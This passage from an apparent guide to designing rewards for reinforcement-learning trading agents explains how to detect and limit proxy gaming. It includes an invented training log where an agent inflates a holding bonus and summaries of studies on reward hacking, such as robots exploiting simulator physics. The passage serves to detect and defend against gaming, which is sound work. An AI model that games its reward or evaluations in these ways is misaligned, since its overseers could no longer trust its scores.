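The owner prefers Steady to Plunge, because Plunge fell 45% below its peak along the way. The reward is the year's profit as a fraction of the starting value, minus $w$ times the last column. With $w = 0.05$, Steady scores 0.10 − 0.0125 = 0.0875 and Plunge scores 0.20 − 0.0625 = 0.1375, so the reward puts them in the wrong order. Correcting it requires

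$$0.10 - 0.25w > 0.20 - 1.25w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > 0.10$$

The owner also prefers Choppy to Cash, since Choppy made USD 6,000 without ever falling far. The reward matches that preference only if $0.06 - 0.80w > 0$, so $w$ has to be below 0.075. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the fault is in the component itself, which counts harmless daily falls as well as dangerous ones.

A better component would count only increases in drawdown beyond 5%. Steady, Choppy and Cash then have no penalty, while Plunge's counted increases sum to at least 0.40. Any weight above 0.25 ranks Steady above Plunge, and no weight ranks Steady or Choppy below Cash.

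The designer should run this check with the actual reward code, including clipping and the discount factor. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a crash 230 days into a history counts for only a tenth of its size when scored from the first day. Each comparison should therefore start shortly before the two histories diverge. It also helps to include histories that imitate known exploits, such as a long run of small gains from a strategy with a hidden risk of ruin.

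Another of the eight checks is for terms that reward a method instead of an outcome. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found such terms in 13 of 19 publications. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Penalties for pyramiding and frequent trading are similar, because an owner who cares about losses and costs has no separate reason to dislike either. The paper recommends defining the true reward separately from any such guidance and reporting the agent's score on both.

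### During training: logging every component

Saidd's simulator is a good model for the log. At every step it records each component's value, its weight, their product, and whether the component is switched on, along with the total reward before and after clipping. The designer can add up each component's products between checkpoints to see how much it contributes to the reward before clipping.

The next table is an invented example of what gaming might look like in such a log. The reward columns are totals over one pass through the training data, and the last column is the return on data the agent hasn't trained on.

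| Training steps | Profit | Holding bonus | Penalties | Total reward | Return on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 400,000 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.08 | 6% |
| 600,000 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 3% |
| 800,000 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.30 | −1% |

The total reward rose tenfold, but profit fell while the holding bonus rose by 0.29. A designer who plotted only the total would think training was going well. The return on unseen data peaked at 400,000 steps.

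A large term isn't always a problem. A fixed hourly fee that the agent pays whatever it does may be the largest term in the log, but it can't affect the agent's choices. The change in each term between checkpoints is more informative than its size. Rare events such as liquidations need their own counts, because an hourly average hides them.

The designer also has to check for gaming often enough to catch it when it starts. In a study of games and simulated robots, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* found that gaming usually began in the middle of training. It emerged gradually in 67% of cases, came and went in 9%, and appeared suddenly, within 10 to 20 episodes, in the other 24%. Saidd evaluates his agents every 10,000 steps, or half a pass through his data, which should be frequent enough to catch most changes. But he evaluates them on the training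 data, so a fall in performance on unseen prices won't appear in his logs.

### After training: tests on unseen periods

After training, the designer repeats the ablations with several seeds and measures the results on periods the agents have never seen. With five seeds, the designer can detect only fairly large differences. The returns of Bertašius's profit-only agents had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points between seeds. If another reward produced the same variation, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a gap of less than 2 points could easily be chance. More seeds don't reduce the effect of market luck, because every agent faces the same prices, so the designer also needs several separate test periods.

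**Measures outside the reward.** Training with a drawdown penalty pushes an agent to make drawdown look good, so drawdown is no longer an independent check. Useful alternatives include the worst single day, the largest position, unrealised losses at the end of the test, and the share of profit that came from the ten best hours. The designer should choose these before seeing the results.

One test is to raise the simulator's trading costs while keeping the agent's policy fixed. Dividing return by turnover gives a rough estimate of the extra cost that would erase the profit. If Saidd's turnover figures are multiples of the account, his full-reward agent breaks even at an extra cost of 0.049% of the amount traded (57.09% divided by 1,157), and his profit-only agent at 0.017%. Opening a position in the earlier example account cost 0.015% in total, so if the true cost were twice what the simulator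 charged, the difference could erase most of the profit-only agent's return.

To test how the agent handles crashes, the designer inserts a sudden price gap into a copy of the test data and shifts all later prices by the same proportion, so that the following returns don't change. The spread should widen at the same time, as it would in a real crash. Repeating the test with the crash at many different points shows how much the agent would lose at each.

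For example, an agent might use leverage of 2 in 95% of hours and 15 in the rest. If the price gaps 5% against its position, it loses 10% of the account at the lower leverage and 75% at the higher. The average loss is about 13%, which looks tolerable, so the results should report the worst case separately. The designer should test gaps in both directions, since a short position loses money when the price jumps up.

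**Simple benchmarks.** Comparing the agent with a buy-and-hold strategy shows whether it has done more than follow the market. Comparing it with holding cash shows whether trading was worthwhile at all, and helps identify an agent that beats a weak baseline only because it barely trades. For future work, Saidd recommends using several random seeds, stress tests and comparisons with rule-based strategies.

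### Telling a bad reward from failed learning

An agent can get poor results even when the reward is right, because it may have failed to find the behaviour that earns a high reward. In that case, changing the weights won't help much.

One way to tell whether the reward is at fault is to use it to score a simple policy the owner likes, such as a fixed trading rule. If the trained agent gets a higher reward than the rule but serves the owner worse, the reward is at fault. If the rule gets the higher reward, the agent didn't learn a better policy that was available under this reward.

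Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, made this comparison in a simulated market where the best policy is known. A broker takes orders from informed clients, who trade on a signal about future prices, and uninformed clients, who trade at random. At each of 5,000 steps, the broker chooses how fast to buy or sell in the wider market, on a scale from −100 to 100. Trading fast is expensive, but trading slowly leaves the broker holding assets whose price may fall.

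They derived each step's reward from the broker's overall payoff and confirmed numerically that the rewards add up to that payoff, apart from unpredictable price changes that average out to zero. They also checked that dividing the game into steps barely changes the best policy. The reward was therefore correct, and any remaining error had to come from learning.

The PPO agents used either a feedforward neural network, which takes only the current state as input, or a recurrent one, which also has a memory. Each kind was trained with five seeds and four million steps.

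| Uninformed clients | Network | Shortfall from the best payoff | Typical error in trading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Feedforward | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| None | Recurrent | 0.69 | 16.3 |
| Random orders | Feedforward | 7.19 | 20.4 |
| Random orders | Recurrent | 39.3 | 31.3 |

The feedforward agent came close to the known solution in the game without uninformed clients, but lost an average of 7.06 in the game with them, where the best policy earns 0.13. A designer who saw only that loss might have started adjusting the reward.

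Wong and Campajola checked several possible causes. To test whether the network was too simple, they trained the same feedforward network to copy the known solution. Its typical error was 2.3 on recorded states and 2.1 when it controlled the trading. They ran this check only without uninformed clients, so it doesn't directly cover the case where PPO failed. But the known solution is a weighted sum of the state variables, with weights that change over time, and random orders add only one variable, so the network could very probably represent the solution for that case too.

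The most revealing test was of the critic, one of the two networks that PPO trains. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the future reward from each state. PPO uses these estimates to help determine which actions to make more likely. At 120 test states, Wong and Campajola compared two trading speeds, one 10 units above the agent's choice and one 10 units below. They simulated 32 futures for each speed and checked whether the critic's estimates favoured the same speed as the simulations.

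The critic picked the better speed 51.7% of the time, or 49.3% when comparisons too close to judge were excluded, which is about as often as a coin flip would. Yet it was good at distinguishing states with high expected rewards from states with low ones, so a designer who measured only how well it predicted total reward would have thought it was working. Wong and Campajola rightly call the poor ranking of actions only a plausible cause of the failure, since they didn't show that a better critic would fix it.

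Two other tests changed the reward without changing the best policy. Multiplying the reward by 100 made the results worse for every seed, and the average payoff fell from −5.75 to −34.99. Potential-based shaping, with the known value of every state as the potential, raised the average payoff by 1.57. The 95% interval for that improvement ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so even an ideal shaping term didn't reliably help the agent.

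A designer can first test the algorithm in a simple artificial market with a known solution, since real trading problems have none. If the agent fails there, the designer can learn little about the reward from its results in a realistic market. The table combines this test with the earlier ones.

| Proxy reward in training | Proxy reward on unseen data | Other measures on unseen data | Likely problem |
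|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than a simple rule's | Low | Poor | Failed learning |
| High | Low | Poor | The agent memorised the training prices |
| High | High | Poor | Proxy gaming |
| High | High | Good until costs rise or orders fill later | A fault in the simulator |

The last column is a starting point for investigation, because an agent can have more than one of these problems at once and a poor result in a single unseen period may be bad luck.

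### Three recent methods for limiting gaming

Researchers have proposed several ways to detect or reduce proxy gaming automatically, but none of the three covered here has a published test on trading.

An **evaluator stress test** changes something that shouldn't affect the quality of the behaviour, such as the formatting of a language model's answer, and checks whether the score changes anyway. For a trading agent, the designer could merge ten small orders into one large order at the same average price. The owner is no better off, so a large rise in the reward would mean the agent can exploit one of its terms.

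*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, first posted in July 2025, reports results for 15 reinforcement-learning environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes. Its detection method caught 81.7% of the gaming, and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged were real gaming. On 1,200 language-model examples, it caught 78.6% of the gaming, and 74.2% of the examples it flagged were real. Using the method to correct agents during training reduced gaming by 54.6% in the reinforcement-learning tests but also lowered performance by 9.1%.

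The paper also reports the same accuracy and 54.6% reduction for an ensemble of six detectors, each designed for one type of gaming, so it is unclear whether the reinforcement-learning results measure the stress test itself.

A larger share of alarms would also be false where gaming is rarer. Experts found gaming in 21.3% of the labelled episodes. If only 5% of a trading agent's episodes involved gaming and the error rates stayed the same, about 59% of the method's alarms would be false. The designer would have to invent new changes to test, because the paper found that such changes don't carry over between fields.

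In a separate experiment in the paper, across 600 training runs, complex rewards increased the frequency of gaming by 9.4%, while rewards that matched the true objective more closely reduced it by 31.2%. Adding a term is therefore worthwhile only if it brings the reward closer to what the owner wants.

**Robust optimisation.** The method that Liu and colleagues published in April 2026 trains the agent to maximise the worst-case bound described earlier, which depends on an assumed correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward. Up to a constant, that bound is

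$$r\,g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

where $g$ is the gain in the proxy over a reference policy, in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from that policy. Take $r = 0.5$. An ambitious policy with $g = 0.5$ and $\chi^2 = 0.5$ scores −0.18. A cautious one with $g = 0.3$ and $\chi^2 = 0.1$ scores +0.06, so the method prefers it even though its proxy gain is smaller.

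The algorithm can't calculate $\chi^2$ directly, so it trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's and estimates $\chi^2$ from how easily the network can tell them apart. Training this network more thoroughly made agents spend less time in situations that the reference policy never visited.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering game and language-model training. It achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier method of penalising departures from the reference policy, which is partly expected because it optimises the worst case. It was competitive with the earlier method on the true reward.

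The version of the method for rewards with known components also identifies the weights under which the agent would perform worst. If a trading agent performed worst with a high weight on drawdown, the designer would know to check that weight first.

**Discounting uncertain rewards.** Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the appeal of actions whose value is uncertain. The method trains five value estimates and also collects reward ratings from three annotators. With the settings used in the experiments, the agent ranks actions by

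$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

where $\mu$ is the average value estimate, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between the five estimates and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between the annotators.

The main tests used a grid in which an agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points while avoiding traps that gave 4 points but harmed the true objective. On the largest grid, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. Singha also tested it on two simulated walking robots. On one, standard agents reached returns of about 350 by exploiting the physics simulator, while agents using the new method stayed near 110, the level of a reference agent that walked normally.

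The grid results are less impressive than they look because the annotators were simulated. One annotator's ratings had five times as much noise at the traps as elsewhere, so the disagreement signal marked the traps in advance. Without the annotators, the method still reduced trap visits on the smallest grid from 16 to 4, so disagreement between the value estimates did help.

The agent could also fail to complete the task even when it avoided the traps. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, exactly the score for using all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and never reaching the goal. On the largest grid, its average reward was 1.23, while walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8. A trading agent that responded the same way would hold cash instead of trading.

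The formula also works poorly for trading when $\mu$ is negative, because dividing by a larger number brings it closer to zero and uncertainty makes a bad action look better. If two actions both have an estimated value of −0.5 and one has a total disagreement of 1, the uncertain action scores −0.25 and the agent chooses it. Negative values are common in a reward made mostly of penalties. Another problem is that the formula depends on the scale of the reward. When profit is a fraction of the account, values and disagreements may be around 0.002, and dividing by 1.002 changes almost nothing. The designer would have to rescale the reward and replace the division with a subtraction, and the grid results wouldn't show whether the changed method works. Training also takes two to three times as long.

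### Trusted policies, early stopping and outside limits

Simpler safeguards also limit gaming, and a designer can combine them with any reward.

Wong and Campajola tested a strict way of keeping an agent close to a trusted policy. They kept the known solution for the broker game fixed and let PPO learn only a small correction to it. They then changed the cost of trading so that the known solution was no longer the best.

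When the cost was halved, the correction improved the payoff for all five seeds, from 0.296 to 0.302 on average. The best possible payoff was 0.530, so the agent closed only 2.2% of the gap. When the cost stayed the same or rose by half, the correction did not reliably improve the payoff. The corrections were tiny, and the largest in the low-cost test was 1.4 on a scale of 100.

This was much safer than learning from scratch, which had produced large losses in the same game, but the agent missed nearly all of the available gain. An agent tied to a trusted policy also inherits that policy's faults, and few owners can start from a policy as good as a known solution.

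**Early stopping** means saving copies of the agent during training and keeping the one that does best on separate data. Wong and Campajola did this because PPO can get worse late in training. They used 50 simulated runs to choose a copy and 250 new ones to test it. Early stopping can also keep a copy saved before the agent discovers an exploit, provided the designer compares the copies on the owner's measures and not on the proxy reward.

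A trading designer can't generate new market history in the same way, so choosing the best copy uses up a period of data, just as choosing weights does. Early stopping also leaves the reward unchanged, so a larger network or a faster algorithm might find the same exploit sooner. Stopping too early is also risky, because an agent may learn to control its positions last, as Chaouki and colleagues found.

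Hard limits in the trading system, such as Saidd's leverage cap and margin check, apply whatever the agent has learned. The agent can't exceed them in exchange for enough profit, as it could if they were penalties in the reward. A limit can still be badly designed. For example, a cap of USD 100,000 per order doesn't stop an agent from building a USD 1,000,000 position with ten orders, so the cap has to apply to the total position.

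Limits also stop good strategies. Consider a rule that shuts the agent down for good once the account falls a fraction $a$ below its starting value. For a strategy with expected annual return $m$ and volatility $s$, the chance that this ever happens is approximately

$$e^{-2ma/s^2}$$

A 10% loss limit would eventually shut down a profitable strategy with an expected return of 5% and volatility of 10% in 37% of cases. A 20% limit would reduce that to 14% but allow twice the loss. A price gap can take the account well past either limit before the system can close the position. The owner therefore also needs to cap position size, so that the largest gap in the crash tests would lose no more than they can afford.
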